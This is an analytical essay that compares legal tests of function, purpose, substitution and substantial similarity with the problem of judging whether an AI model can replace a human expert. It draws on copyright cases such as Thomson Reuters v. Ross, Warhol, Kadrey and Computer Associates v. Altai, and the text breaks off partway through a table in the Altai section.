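# How courts judge what an artifact does, and what their methods offer AI capability evaluation

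## What function, purpose and substitution mean

Courts and regulators often have to decide what a manufactured thing is for, whether it is the same in substance as another thing, and whether people can use it in place of the other. These questions come up in copyright, patent, product regulation and competition law, and judges have developed tests for them. People who evaluate AI systems now face similar questions. Developers train a general-purpose AI model for a wide range of tasks, so it has no single purpose to check it against. Evaluators can score it on an exam, but a high score does not show that a team could use the model in place of a human expert.

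At least one developer's policy now depends on this difference. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, plans stronger safeguards under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) once a model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts a team would need to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

### Design function, use function and capability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* entry gives the standard definition of an artifact as an object that somebody intentionally produces, by modifying some material, for a purpose. This excludes wood shavings, which are not produced intentionally, and a stick that someone throws for a dog without modifying it. Some philosophers count software as an artifact, and on that view an AI model is one too.

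An artifact's design function is what its maker meant it to do, and its use function is what people use it to do. The legal philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg applies this distinction to law, treated as a kind of artifact. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2025) reports his objection that design function cannot explain how a thing's function changes, or why later users see it differently from its creator. A capability is what an artifact can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone intends it or ever tries it.

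The manufacturer of a flat-bladed screwdriver designed it to turn screws. When a householder who owns no chisel uses it with a hammer to cut a shallow hinge recess in a door frame, its use function for that afternoon is to cut wood. Whether it has the capability to cut wood depends on conditions that somebody has to state. With a hammer, it can cut soft pine if neatness isn't a great concern, but it can't cut a tight joint in oak.

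The screwdriver is not a chisel by design, but it is one by the householder's use, and by capability it is one for rough work in soft wood. An identical screwdriver still in its packet would cut the same pine just as well, but it has no use function yet. If the tip snaps off, the tool keeps its design function but loses the capability, which is why its owner can call it broken.

Philosophers disagree about what gives an artifact its function. Karen Neander holds that an intention is enough, so someone who pounds in a nail with the heel of a shoe immediately gives the heel that function. Beth Preston, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, separates proper functions from system functions. A kind of object has a proper function because people have repeatedly reproduced it for some effect, while its system function is the part it plays in a current arrangement. The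 proper function of a plate is to hold food, but a plate placed under a potted plant has the system function of a saucer.

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, tie functions to "use plans", the series of actions by which someone uses an object to reach a goal. Designers make these plans and pass them on to users. A screwdriver can be a bottle opener under one plan, but opening paint cans with it remains an alternative use, because the plan society recognises for screwdrivers is for driving screws. Some objects have two recognised plans and a different function under each. People take aspirin in occasional high doses for pain and in low daily doses to prevent blood clots. Rabanos and Spaić go further and argue that a use function can become an object's proper function over time.

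Houkes and Vermaas remark in passing that use plans separate an artifact's functions from the other things it can do, such as a car's noise and pollution. This matters more for dangerous AI than the points above, because a theory of function can leave those other things aside, while an evaluator of dangerous capabilities has to study them. The developer did not design the model to help with weapons, and perhaps nobody has used it that way, so examining its design function and use function would not reveal the problem. Only asking what the model can do could reveal it before somebody exploited it.

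It is also hard to say what a general-purpose object is for. Houkes and Vermaas noted that mobile phones and electronic organisers "play a role in many determinate use plans, or none clearly". The European Union's AI Act links generality to the variety of a system's uses, but *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that the number of uses depends on how coarsely one describes them. If the use is "social media", a system looks very general, but by that standard utilities such as encryption routines look even more general. If the use is "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text), the same system looks narrow. The paper settles on counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform.

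Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, also notes that the more broadly one states what a system is designed to do, the wider the kind of artifact the statement describes. Ferrario recommends that developers report intended purpose precisely enough for others to test it. This is sound advice for a system that sorts emergency patients by priority, but it is harder to follow for a model whose purpose is, roughly, to help with whatever people ask.

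### Aids, substitutes and baselines

A substitute for something removes a given user's need for it in a given task. An aid makes the user better at the task but doesn't remove that need. A pocket calculator can be both, since it aids an accountant and replaces the clerk who used to add up the columns. Whether one thing can substitute for another also depends on the user. A householder can use a screwdriver in place of a chisel, but a cabinetmaker would not. Anthropic has thresholds of both sorts. An earlier one in its policy concerns aid, and covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to produce weapons of known kinds.

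Uplift is how much better a person or team performs with a model than without it. The baseline is whatever resources people are assumed to have without the model. Absolute ability is simply how well somebody, or the model by itself, performs. Some invented numbers show how far these can come apart. Suppose that 100 teams in each of six situations attempt a hard engineering task, and that these are the numbers that succeed:

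| Team | No model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a specialist | 10 | 30 | 78 |
| With a specialist | 80 | 90 | 85 |

Model A triples the success rate of teams that have no specialist, from 10% to 30%, an uplift of 20 percentage points. It is still no substitute for a specialist, because teams with a specialist and no model succeed 80% of the time. Model B raises the success rate of teams without a specialist to 78%, almost what they would have achieved by hiring one. Uplift compares the same kind of team with and without the model, while substitution compares a team that has only the model with a team that has only the specialist. Whether 78% is close enough to 80%, or whether 60% would have been enough, depends on what the team needs.

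Suppose instead that the baseline teams, still without a specialist, already had last year's model and succeeded 75 times with it. Model B's uplift would then be only three points, but the model would replace the specialist just as well. A developer that compared each new model only with the previous one could report a small uplift every time and still end up with a full substitute for the specialist. Anthropic guards against this with its example of a baseline, a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023.

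The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares several definitions. A RAND paper counts any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties the term to bad actors and harmful tasks in the real world. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means changes between versions of a model, not changes in human performance. *Principles and Guidelines* also notes that many capability thresholds mention expert-level work without saying whether the human in the comparison already has AI, which makes a difference of 65 points in the invented example.

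Even a well-defined baseline is hard to maintain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, describes the usual design, in which one group gets AI tools and a control group gets the internet without them. But search engines now include AI in their results, and participants in the control group can use a chatbot at home. If the model does help, AI use in the control group would tend to make the measured uplift too small.

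Test scores have a different weakness. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which evaluators grade a model's output, and those tasks may cover only part of the work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls this risk "construct underrepresentation", meaning that the measure captures only the part of performance that the model makes easier. An expert also decides which problem to tackle and notices when a plausible result is wrong, but a model can score very well on a benchmark that tests neither skill.

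*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) illustrates a possible next step after a benchmark. It concerns CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computations behind published research. Once the benchmark was saturated, meaning that scores had little room left to rise, the researchers ran a small randomized study with 5 human participants and 20 papers. Participants who worked with an agent finished sooner and recovered better from obstacles. The study had no known right answers to check the reproductions against, so it could not establish whether they were correct, and all five participants were coauthors of the study. The result is encouraging evidence about speed, but a person took part in every session, so even at face value it concerns agents as aids to people, not as substitutes for them.

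### The legal vocabulary

The legal tests come from different fields with different aims. Copyright judges look at the purpose of a copy in order to protect authors without stifling new work. Competition authorities ask what customers would switch to, because those alternatives limit a firm's power to raise prices. Medicines regulators look at a product's purpose to decide which safety rules it must meet. No court or regulator appears to have applied any of these tests to a dangerous AI capability. Applying them this way means reasoning by analogy, and a test may suit AI capabilities badly even if it works well in its own field.

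The burden of proof and the standard of proof recur in all of these fields. The burden determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle a question, and the standard determines how strong the evidence must be for that side to win. An American dispute about overtime pay illustrates both. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, employers must pay overtime unless they prove that a worker falls within an exemption. A company called EMD argued that its sales representatives were exempt as outside salespeople. According to Law Week Colorado's *US Supreme Court Rules Preponderance of Evidence Standard Applies for FLSA Exemptions*, the trial court found EMD liable because the company had not proved this by clear and convincing evidence. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the usual civil standard applied instead, preponderance of the evidence,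 which HR Dive glosses as "more likely than not". The ruling lowered the standard EMD had to meet but left the burden of proof with the company.

A standard of proof is an instruction to whoever decides the facts about how confident society thinks they should be in the conclusion, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Addington v Texas* (1979). In that case, the Court required clear and convincing evidence, the middle standard, before a state could commit a person to a mental institution against their will, to balance the individual's rights against the state's concerns. Criminal convictions require the highest standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court reasoned in *In re Winship* (1970) that a society that values each person's good name and freedom should not convict anyone while there is reasonable doubt about their guilt.

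If the evidence leaves a judge 60 percent sure of a claim, the party that has to prove it wins under the ordinary civil standard and loses under the other two. At exactly 50 percent, that party loses under all three. So if nobody can tell whether a model could replace an expert, whoever has the burden of proof loses, whether that is a developer who must prove that the model could not or a regulator who must prove that it could. Anthropic recommends that developers "make a strong argument" that their safeguards are adequate, which puts the burden of proof on the developer but leaves the standard of proof vague.

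Lawyers also separate questions of fact from questions of law. How EMD's representatives spent their working days was a question of fact, while which standard of proof governed the exemption was a question of law. A jury usually finds the facts, or a judge if there is no jury. Appeal courts are slow to disturb those findings, but they decide questions of law afresh. Many disputes involve both kinds of question, because even when the facts are agreed, someone must decide whether they fit a legal category. The same is true in AI evaluation, where what a model did in an evaluation is a question of fact, but whether that amounts to "substituting" for an expert depends partly on what the word means.

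In the United States, a judge may decide a case without a trial, by summary judgment, when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that could affect the outcome and the law favours the side that asked for the judgment. The judge does not weigh conflicting evidence and must read it in the light most favourable to the other side. A reasonable disagreement about such a fact is therefore enough to send the case to trial.

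Legal standards also differ in how much they leave to judgment. A rule attaches a result to a definite fact. For example, anyone who drives above the speed limit is speeding. Other tests have elements, all of which the claimant must prove. In a negligence case, these include a duty of care, a breach of that duty and harm caused by the breach, so a claimant who proves an appalling breach but no harm gets nothing. Still other tests list factors that the judge weighs together, as when a family court decides where a child should live, and a strong showing on one factor can make up for a weak showing on another. Factors adapt better than rules to unusual cases and are harder to game, but they make outcomes harder to predict because two careful judges may disagree.

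Whether a test treats skills as elements, which are all required, or as factors, which are weighed together, can decide the result. A model might design experiments as well as any specialist but give poor advice when an experiment goes wrong. It falls short of replacing the specialist if both skills are elements, but its strength in design might be enough if they are factors.

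## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: whether a copied work serves the same purpose and takes the same market

American judges weigh factors in this way when they decide whether copying is fair, and two of the factors concern a copy's purpose and whether it takes the place of the original. Copying protected material without permission normally infringes copyright. Fair use is a defence that the copier must prove. It lets a critic quote from a novel under review, for example, because a ban on all copying would obstruct the new work that copyright exists to encourage.

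Congress listed four factors in section 107 of the Copyright Act:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work (it is easier to justify copying from a factual work than from a novel)
- the amount and importance of what the copier took, compared with the whole work
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

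Purpose and market effect usually matter most. These two factors were decisive in a long dispute between Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, and Ross Intelligence, a startup that trained an AI search engine on material derived from Westlaw editors' writing.

### Campbell, Oracle and Warhol

The modern test of purpose comes from *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994). The rap group 2 Live Crew had recorded a parody of Roy Orbison's song "Oh, Pretty Woman", and an appeals court had ruled against the group largely because it sold the recording for profit. The Supreme Court reversed. Justice David Souter wrote that judges should ask whether a new work merely takes the place of the original or adds something with a further purpose or different character. He called the second kind of use "transformative" and said that the more transformative a use is, the less its commercial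 nature counts against it.

Souter also limited the kinds of market harm that count. A harsh review may reduce a play's ticket sales, but it doesn't substitute for seeing the play, so copyright gives the playwright no claim for the lost sales. The same goes for a parody that makes the original look foolish. However, 2 Live Crew's parody was also a rap song, and Orbison's publisher was entitled to license ordinary rap versions. Neither side had produced evidence about whether the parody hurt that market. 2 Live Crew had the burden of proving fair use and couldn't meet it without such evidence, so the Court sent the case back for further proceedings.

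In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java programming platform when it built Android, its operating system for phones. Those lines labelled and organised common computing tasks, and copying them let programmers who knew Java use commands they had already learned. The Supreme Court held by six votes to two that the copying was fair use. Justice Stephen Breyer found the purpose transformative because Google had used the lines to create a new platform for smartphones. On market effect, the jury had heard evidence that Android did not replace the Java product and that Java's original owner was badly placed to succeed in phones. Breyer also explained that a jury can find underlying facts, such as whether a market suffered harm, but whether those facts amount to fair use is a question of law for judges.

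After these two decisions, a copier could hope to win by describing the new work's purpose broadly enough, but *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) made that harder. The photographer Lynn Goldsmith took a portrait of the musician Prince in 1981. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to let an artist use it once as a reference for an illustration. The artist, Andy Warhol, made a whole series of portraits from the photograph. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put one of them, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative issue, and paid Goldsmith nothing.

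The foundation argued that Warhol had turned a picture of a vulnerable young man into a comment on celebrity. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for a majority of seven, focused on the use Goldsmith was complaining about, the 2016 licence to the magazine, and compared it with the uses Goldsmith made of her own photograph. Magazines paid for both portraits of Prince to illustrate stories about him. The purposes were substantially the same and the licence was commercial, so this factor favoured Goldsmith. The Court expressed no view on whether Warhol had acted fairly when he made the series. Justice Neil Gorsuch added in a concurrence that displaying the same image in a nonprofit museum might well be fair.

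Sotomayor tied the description of the use to the particular act that had led to the complaint. A judge who skips this step can get almost any answer. *Orange Prince* and the photograph have little in common if the use is "commenting on fame", but they are nearly interchangeable if it is "illustrating an article about Prince". The same difficulty came up with AI systems, which look general or narrow depending on how coarsely one describes their uses. Somebody who asks whether an AI model can replace an expert could likewise name the user and the task before comparing the model with the expert.

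### How Ross trained its search engine

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, set out the facts for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. Judicial opinions are public, and anyone can copy them. Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and try to keep each one within 800 characters. Clicking a headnote takes the user to the passage of the opinion that supports it.

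Three computer science students at the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. Their search engine took a question in plain language and returned relevant passages from a bank of about ten million opinions. It was not generative AI and wrote no text of its own. To train it, Ross needed examples of legal questions with good and bad answers, and hired LegalEase Solutions to prepare them.

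LegalEase produced about 25,000 memos. Each contained one legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The drafters could easily frame the questions from thousands of Westlaw headnotes. An invented example is the headnote "A landlord who keeps a deposit without giving written reasons must repay it." A drafter could turn this into a question, then follow Westlaw's link to the supporting passage and mark that passage "great". According to Montgomery-Reeves, the "great" passages were most often the ones Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The memos therefore drew on both the Westlaw editors' wording and their judgment about which passage answered which question.

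The figure of 2,243 headnotes comes from a narrower comparison. An expert for Ross had said that the memo questions for a batch of 2,830 headnotes closely resembled the headnotes but differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, checked the batch by comparing each headnote with the memo question and the opinion. He needed all three texts because a headnote can stay very close to the court's own words, and a memo question similar to such a headnote could have come straight from the opinion. For 2,243 headnotes, he found the question so close to the headnote and so far from the opinion that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. Ross did not contest on appeal that the drafters had copied. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that Bibas also relied on his own judgment, as an ordinary user of Westlaw, to find "substantial similarity", a separate test of whether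 a copier took enough protected material to infringe.

The evidence that Ross was a substitute for Westlaw came mostly from Ross's own conduct. Its advertisements compared the two products and offered prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Its executives hoped that Ross would replace Westlaw for customers, and some law firms switched.

The executives' hopes and the advertisements are evidence of design function, and the firms that switched are evidence of use function. None of this evidence measures how well Ross answered legal questions. That matters little in a copyright case, because Thomson Reuters loses a subscription when a firm leaves, even if the firm later regrets it. The omission would be a serious weakness in a case about dangerous capabilities, which depends on what a model can do.

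### Why Judge Bibas changed his mind

Bibas, a Third Circuit judge, heard this case as a visiting trial judge in Delaware. In September 2023 he refused to decide fair use without a jury. He thought the purpose of the copying depended on what the software did with the headnotes. The copying might be a harmless step towards something new if the software only analyzed patterns of language to find passages in public opinions, but it was harder to excuse if Ross used the headnotes to reproduce the editors' creative drafting. Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS* describes how he drew on earlier cases in which judges had accepted word-for-word copying at an intermediate stage because the public never saw the copy.

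He then postponed the trial four days before it was due to begin and invited both sides to renew their requests for summary judgment, which Mondaq calls a near-total reversal. On 11 February 2025 he ruled that Ross's use was not fair.

One reason was that he no longer saw much for a jury to decide. According to the law firm Jenner & Block, he now thought the remaining disputes were about how to apply the law, with no real disagreement about past events, intentions or predictions. Under *Google v. Oracle*, applying the law to settled facts is the judge's job.

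He also judged the purpose differently. In 2023 he had focused on what happened inside the training process. In 2025, guided by *Warhol*, he focused on Ross's goal of building a legal research tool to compete with Westlaw. He now thought the cases about intermediate copying were a poor match, because they concerned computer programs, where a rival often had to copy code to reach ideas that nobody owns, whereas Ross could have paid lawyers to write questions from scratch.

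His view of market effect followed from this. Maynard, Reichman and colleagues (2025) recount that he had first thought Ross might serve a different purpose as a new kind of research platform, but he concluded that Ross had intended to compete and had failed to prove otherwise. Tech Policy Press notes that he identified two markets, the existing one for legal research platforms and a potential one for data to train legal AI. He held that an effect on the potential market could count even if Thomson Reuters had never used its own data that way.

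Ross won the other two factors because headnotes are not very creative and Ross's customers never saw them. Bibas gave these factors less weight than purpose and market effect.

The software apparently worked the same way in 2025 as it had in 2023. The judge mainly changed his description of what Ross was doing, from teaching a machine about legal language to building a rival to Westlaw. Both descriptions are accurate, so he could not have chosen between them just by learning more about the software.

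### The appeal

The judges at the hearing on 11 June 2026 asked mostly about purpose and market effect, according to LawSites (2026). In its brief, Thomson Reuters (2025) had put market effect ahead of the other factors. Ross relied on a broader idea, which Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* summarises as using existing technology as a "springboard" for new technology.

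Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, told the judges that Thomson Reuters had recently spent a lot of money to get the same fundamental technology from another company. In the transcript released by the Third Circuit (2026), he said copyright is "not a market protection system". Judge Montgomery-Reeves then asked about Thomson Reuters' own use of its headnotes for training. In her later opinion, she noted that the company had used them to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw. This made it harder for Ross to argue that training a search engine was a new purpose for the headnotes.

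On 29 September 2026 the three judges upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters. They held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright because the editors chose which legal issue each one would cover and how to word it. When considering the purpose of Ross's use, Judge Montgomery-Reeves acknowledged that training was an intermediate step, which "arguably presents a slight degree of difference in use" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). But Ross had trained the program to benefit its legal research platform, so the use was "minimally transformative at best".

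The judges applied *Warhol*'s method to software. They compared what customers would do with Ross's product with what they did with Westlaw, and the use in both cases was legal research. They gave little weight to the technical step in between. Montgomery-Reeves summed up the case against Ross by saying that it had "aspired to be a direct competitor" and had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose.

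The ruling was among the first from any US appeals court on AI training and fair use, but its reach is uncertain. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the judges stressed they were not deciding a case about generative AI. Lawyers still expected other litigants to test the reasoning almost at once. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, found that as of 5 November the courts had not settled whether AI companies may train on copyrighted work, and no appellate ruling appears to have settled it since. Ross shut down in 2021, but Ambrogi (2026), in *As ROSS Seeks to Come Back from the Dead, Clio Sues*, reported that it seemed to be trying to restart, and that the legal software company Clio had sued to avoid having to resume supplying it with case law.

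### Bartz and Kadrey on market dilution

Two trial judges in San Francisco had already considered generative AI within days of each other in June 2025. Both found that training a language model on books was highly transformative, because the developer used the books to build a tool that can write almost anything. They disagreed about market harm.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over the use of their books to train Claude. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, but that fair use did not excuse the pirated copies Anthropic had downloaded to keep in a central library. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies of their work, but they argued that it would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this argument to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will lead to more competing books, and said that the Copyright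 Act does not protect authors from that sort of competition.

Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison between training a model and teaching a pupil in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a suit thirteen authors brought over Meta's Llama models. A pupil who learns from books may write a few of her own, he reasoned, but one person with a language model can produce an enormous number with little effort. He called the resulting harm "market dilution", which occurs when a model's output competes with the books the model was trained on, even if no sentence in the output copies them.

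Suppose a romance novelist usually sells 10,000 copies of each book, and sales fall to 7,000 after machine-written romances fill the online shops. None of the new books copies her plots or prose. On Alsup's view, she lost the 3,000 sales to ordinary competition. On Chhabria's view, they can count as substitution, because readers bought machine-written romances instead of hers and the developer copied books to make that possible. Chhabria expected the effect to vary. It might be strong for formulaic fiction and weak for famous authors whose readers specifically want their work.

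Even so, Meta won. The authors had mainly argued that Llama could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of fees for licensing the books as training data. In tests, Llama produced no more than about 50 words from any of the books, even with prompts designed to extract them. Chhabria rejected the licensing argument as circular, because any copier could have paid for a licence, and so all copying would count as market harm. His reasoning is hard to reconcile with that of Bibas, who a few months earlier had been willing to count a potential market for training data, but Alsup had also rejected the licensing argument.

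The market dilution argument might have succeeded, but the authors barely raised it and had no meaningful evidence for it. Meta submitted expert analysis that found no effect on sales of their books. The authors could have answered with sales figures for comparable titles before and after similar AI-written books appeared, or with a demonstration that Llama could write books that readers would buy in place of theirs. They would also have needed a comparison with a model trained without their books, since that model might have flooded the same market. Without such evidence there was no genuine factual dispute for a jury, so Chhabria granted summary judgment. He stressed that the authors lost because they made the wrong arguments and failed to build a record for the right one, and that he had not found Meta's conduct lawful in general.

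The comparison with Ross shows how much depends on who produces evidence. Ross and Meta both had the burden of proving fair use. Ross lost partly because it did not show that the relevant markets would be unaffected. In *Kadrey*, Meta offered some evidence of no harm, which was enough because nobody rebutted it. Reading *Kadrey* as a finding that language models do not harm the market for books would be the same mistake as treating a missing evaluation as proof that a model is safe. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) likewise describes both June decisions as limited to the records before the judges.

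Chhabria's theory has drawn criticism from people who favour broad fair use. In *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025), Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that supports authors who want their work to reach wide audiences, objects that he conflated the interests of copyright holders, existing authors and future authors. The group thinks a licensing market would mostly enrich large publishers and platforms. It also argues that under his logic classic fair uses such as parody and criticism might not qualify. The last objection seems too strong, since under *Campbell* the harm a parody does by ridicule already doesn't count against fair use, and Chhabria was concerned with books that readers buy in place of other books. The worry about who would receive the money is more persuasive, but it is a policy argument and doesn't show that dilution is not a market effect.

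### UpCodes and verbatim copying

Publishing whole documents word for word is not necessarily less fair than copying them without showing anyone the copy, as the Third Circuit's decision in *ASTM v. UpCodes* shows. The court decided that case in April 2026, five months before *Ross*. The American Society for Testing and Materials (ASTM), a nonprofit, writes technical standards that governments sometimes incorporate into building laws. UpCodes, a for-profit startup, put such standards online. ASTM asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop the publication while the case continued.

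The trial judge refused because UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defence. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the judge considered the publication transformative because its purpose was to give the public access to the law, even though it was partly commercial. The standards were mainly factual once they had become law, and copying them in full was reasonable because lawmakers had incorporated them in full. The effect on the market was "at best equivocal". The appeals court affirmed. The courts were predicting who would win, at an early stage and after limited exchange of evidence, so their decisions are weaker authority than a final judgment.

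The amount of text that reaches the public is a poor guide to whether two things serve the same purpose. UpCodes prevailed even though its customers could read the standards in full, whereas Ross lost without letting its customers read any of the headnotes. A builder reads a standard to learn what the law requires, while an engineer may read the same words to learn good practice.

Copyhype's *Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?* (2026) criticises the decision for appearing to favour UpCodes because of how it makes money. It argues that once a judge has considered purpose and market effect, the business model should carry no separate weight. This criticism has some merit, because a service that gives documents away and charges for extra features may still take readers from the organisation that sells the documents.

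### Whether purpose can be judged separately from market harm

If purpose and market effect are separate factors, a judge who weighs them has two pieces of information. If they are really the same factor under two names, the judge is counting one piece of information twice. The cases give some reason for concern:

| Case | Purpose favoured | Market effect favoured |
|---|---|---|
| *Campbell* (1994) | Copier | Left open for lack of evidence |
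| *Google v. Oracle* (2021) | Copier | Copier |
| *Warhol* (2023) | Owner | Not before the Supreme Court |
| *Ross* (trial ruling, 2025) | Owner | Owner |
| *Bartz* (training only, 2025) | Copier | Copier |
| *Kadrey* (2025) | Copier | Copier, for lack of evidence |
| *UpCodes* (2026) | Copier | Equivocal at best |

In these seven cases, purpose never favoured one side while market effect clearly favoured the other. Seven cases are too few to prove much, and some agreement is natural because a copy with the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it. Sotomayor explained in *Warhol* that purpose concerns whether the two uses are capable of substituting for each other, while market effect concerns actual or potential substitution in the market. The two factors can still favour different sides. For example, copies for a classroom might have a favoured purpose and still satisfy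 demand for the original.

Purpose and market effect are hard to separate in *Ross* because the same facts are evidence of both. An advertisement comparing Ross with Westlaw helps establish what Ross was for and also suggests that Ross would take Westlaw's customers.

Critics of the *Ross* rulings say that the judges let competition settle too much. Authors Alliance (2025) filed a brief supporting Ross, and its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) says the appeal decision does "a disservice to fair use". It also says the judges misapplied "merger", the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Critics quoted by Project DISCO complained that Bibas had not dealt with earlier cases in his 2025 ruling, including those about plagiarism detectors, digitised libraries for text analysis and a search engine for books. In each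 of these, judges found it fair to copy whole works to build a tool with a different function.

Defenders can answer that nobody uses a plagiarism detector in place of the essays it checks, whereas law firms did use Ross in place of Westlaw. But Ross replaced Westlaw as a whole service, and subscribers pay largely for search and access to public court opinions. It is less clear that Ross replaced the headnotes, which were all it had copied and which its customers never received. A court that measures harm to the whole service may blame the copying for some losses that a rival trained on independently written questions would have caused anyway.

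The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, takes the opposite side. In a brief in *Kadrey*, it argued that Meta's purpose was not transformative and that a transformative purpose would not have decided the case anyway. The group's Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the appeal ruling as a warning to companies that train generative models. The Scholarly Kitchen (2025) had made a more cautious version of this argument about the trial ruling. It said that all AI training begins with the kind of copying Ross did, but that fair use depends on the facts of each case and owners will not win them all.

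Chhabria's reasoning separates the two factors most clearly. He accepted that Meta's purpose was highly transformative but still thought that proof of market dilution could defeat its fair use defense. If he is right, a product can have a very different purpose from the works it was trained on and still replace them in the market. Two things can also share a purpose without one replacing the other. A textbook and a tutor both teach chemistry, but a student who cannot tell where an experiment went wrong may still need the tutor.

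## Altai and Graver Tank: how courts decide that two things are the same in substance

A copier needs the defence of fair use only if the copying would otherwise infringe. American copyright law finds infringement only where there is "substantial similarity" between the copy and the protected parts of the original. The comparison is simple when somebody photocopies a chapter, but much harder when no two lines match and the owner claims that the copier took the underlying structure. Judges in patent cases have a similar problem when a competitor changes one ingredient of a patented product and keeps the others.

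Judges in both copyright and patent law look beyond literal differences, since a copier could otherwise escape liability by changing trivial details, but their methods differ greatly. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a copyright case about scheduling software, the judges discarded most of what two programs had in common before comparing what remained. In *Graver Tank v. Linde* (1950), a patent case about a welding material, the Supreme Court considered whether one ingredient did the same job as another. Courts must now make that comparison for every element of a patented invention.

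### The rewritten program in Altai

Judge Walker (1992) wrote the opinion in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Computer Associates sold CA-SCHEDULER, a program that decided when an IBM mainframe would run each of its jobs. Each mainframe used one of three operating systems, and a program written for one system needed changes to run on another. Computer Associates therefore included a component called ADAPTER, which translated the scheduler's requests for whichever operating system the customer had.

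Altai sold a rival scheduler called ZEKE and wanted a version for a second operating system. James Williams, an Altai employee, recruited his old friend Claude Arney, a programmer at Computer Associates. Arney brought copies of ADAPTER's source code with him, knowing that this breached his employment agreements. He persuaded Williams that ZEKE needed the same kind of component, but didn't mention where he got the idea. He then wrote one called OSCAR, taking about 30% of its code from ADAPTER.

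Computer Associates discovered the copying in 1988 and sued. Arney then told Williams which sections he had copied. Williams kept him off the project and assigned eight programmers who had never worked on OSCAR to write replacements. They had a description of the operating system services that ZEKE needed, but not the ADAPTER code. After about six months they finished OSCAR 3.5, which had almost no lines in common with ADAPTER. Altai accepted that the earlier version, OSCAR 3.4, infringed, and it stopped contesting an award of $364,444. The copyright dispute on appeal was about OSCAR 3.5.

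Computer Associates argued that OSCAR 3.5 still had ADAPTER's structure, meaning the way the program divided its work into modules, the information those modules exchanged, and the services it requested from the operating system. The argument was reasonable because Congress had classified computer programs as literary works, and a playwright who copies another play scene by scene can infringe its copyright even after rewriting every line.

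But much of a program's structure exists to make the program work, and copyright does not protect ideas, processes or methods of operation. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), the Third Circuit had treated a program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary for that purpose as protected expression. The "idea" of the program in that case was the efficient management of a dental laboratory, which left nearly all of its structure protected. Walker rejected this approach because a program consists of many smaller programs, each with its own idea. A single broad description would have settled most of the dispute before anyone looked at the details, as with the purpose of the Prince portraits in *Warhol*.

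### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

Walker recommended three steps instead. The first, abstraction, breaks the original program into levels, from its lines of code up to its ultimate purpose. This roughly reverses the order in which a programmer designs a program. He took the idea from Judge Learned Hand, who had observed in a 1930 case about a play that a work can be described in more and more general terms by leaving out more of what happens in it. At some point the description becomes too general for copyright to protect. Hand wrote that "nobody has ever been able to fix" that boundary.

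The second step, filtration, is to examine each level and remove whatever copyright does not protect. Walker named several reasons for removing something besides its being a bare idea:

- Efficiency left the programmer with only one or two practical ways to do it.
- Something outside the program dictated it, such as the computer, other software, the customer's industry or common programming practice.
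- It was already in the public domain.

In the last step, comparison, the judge asks whether the defendant copied any of what remains and how important the copied part is to the original program as a whole.

Suppose that a programmer writes a short program that emails library users about overdue books. At the lowest level of abstraction it is a few hundred lines of code. Above that it is a set of parts that exchange information, and at the top it is simply a way to remind people to return books. A judge might filter the parts like this:

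| Part of the program | Why the programmer wrote it that way | Result of filtration |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the list of loans | The library's catalogue supplies the list in a fixed format | Removed (external factor) |
| Checks whether a due date has passed | There is only one efficient way to compare two dates | Removed (efficiency) |
| Sorts users by name | The programmer used a freely available routine | Removed (public domain) |
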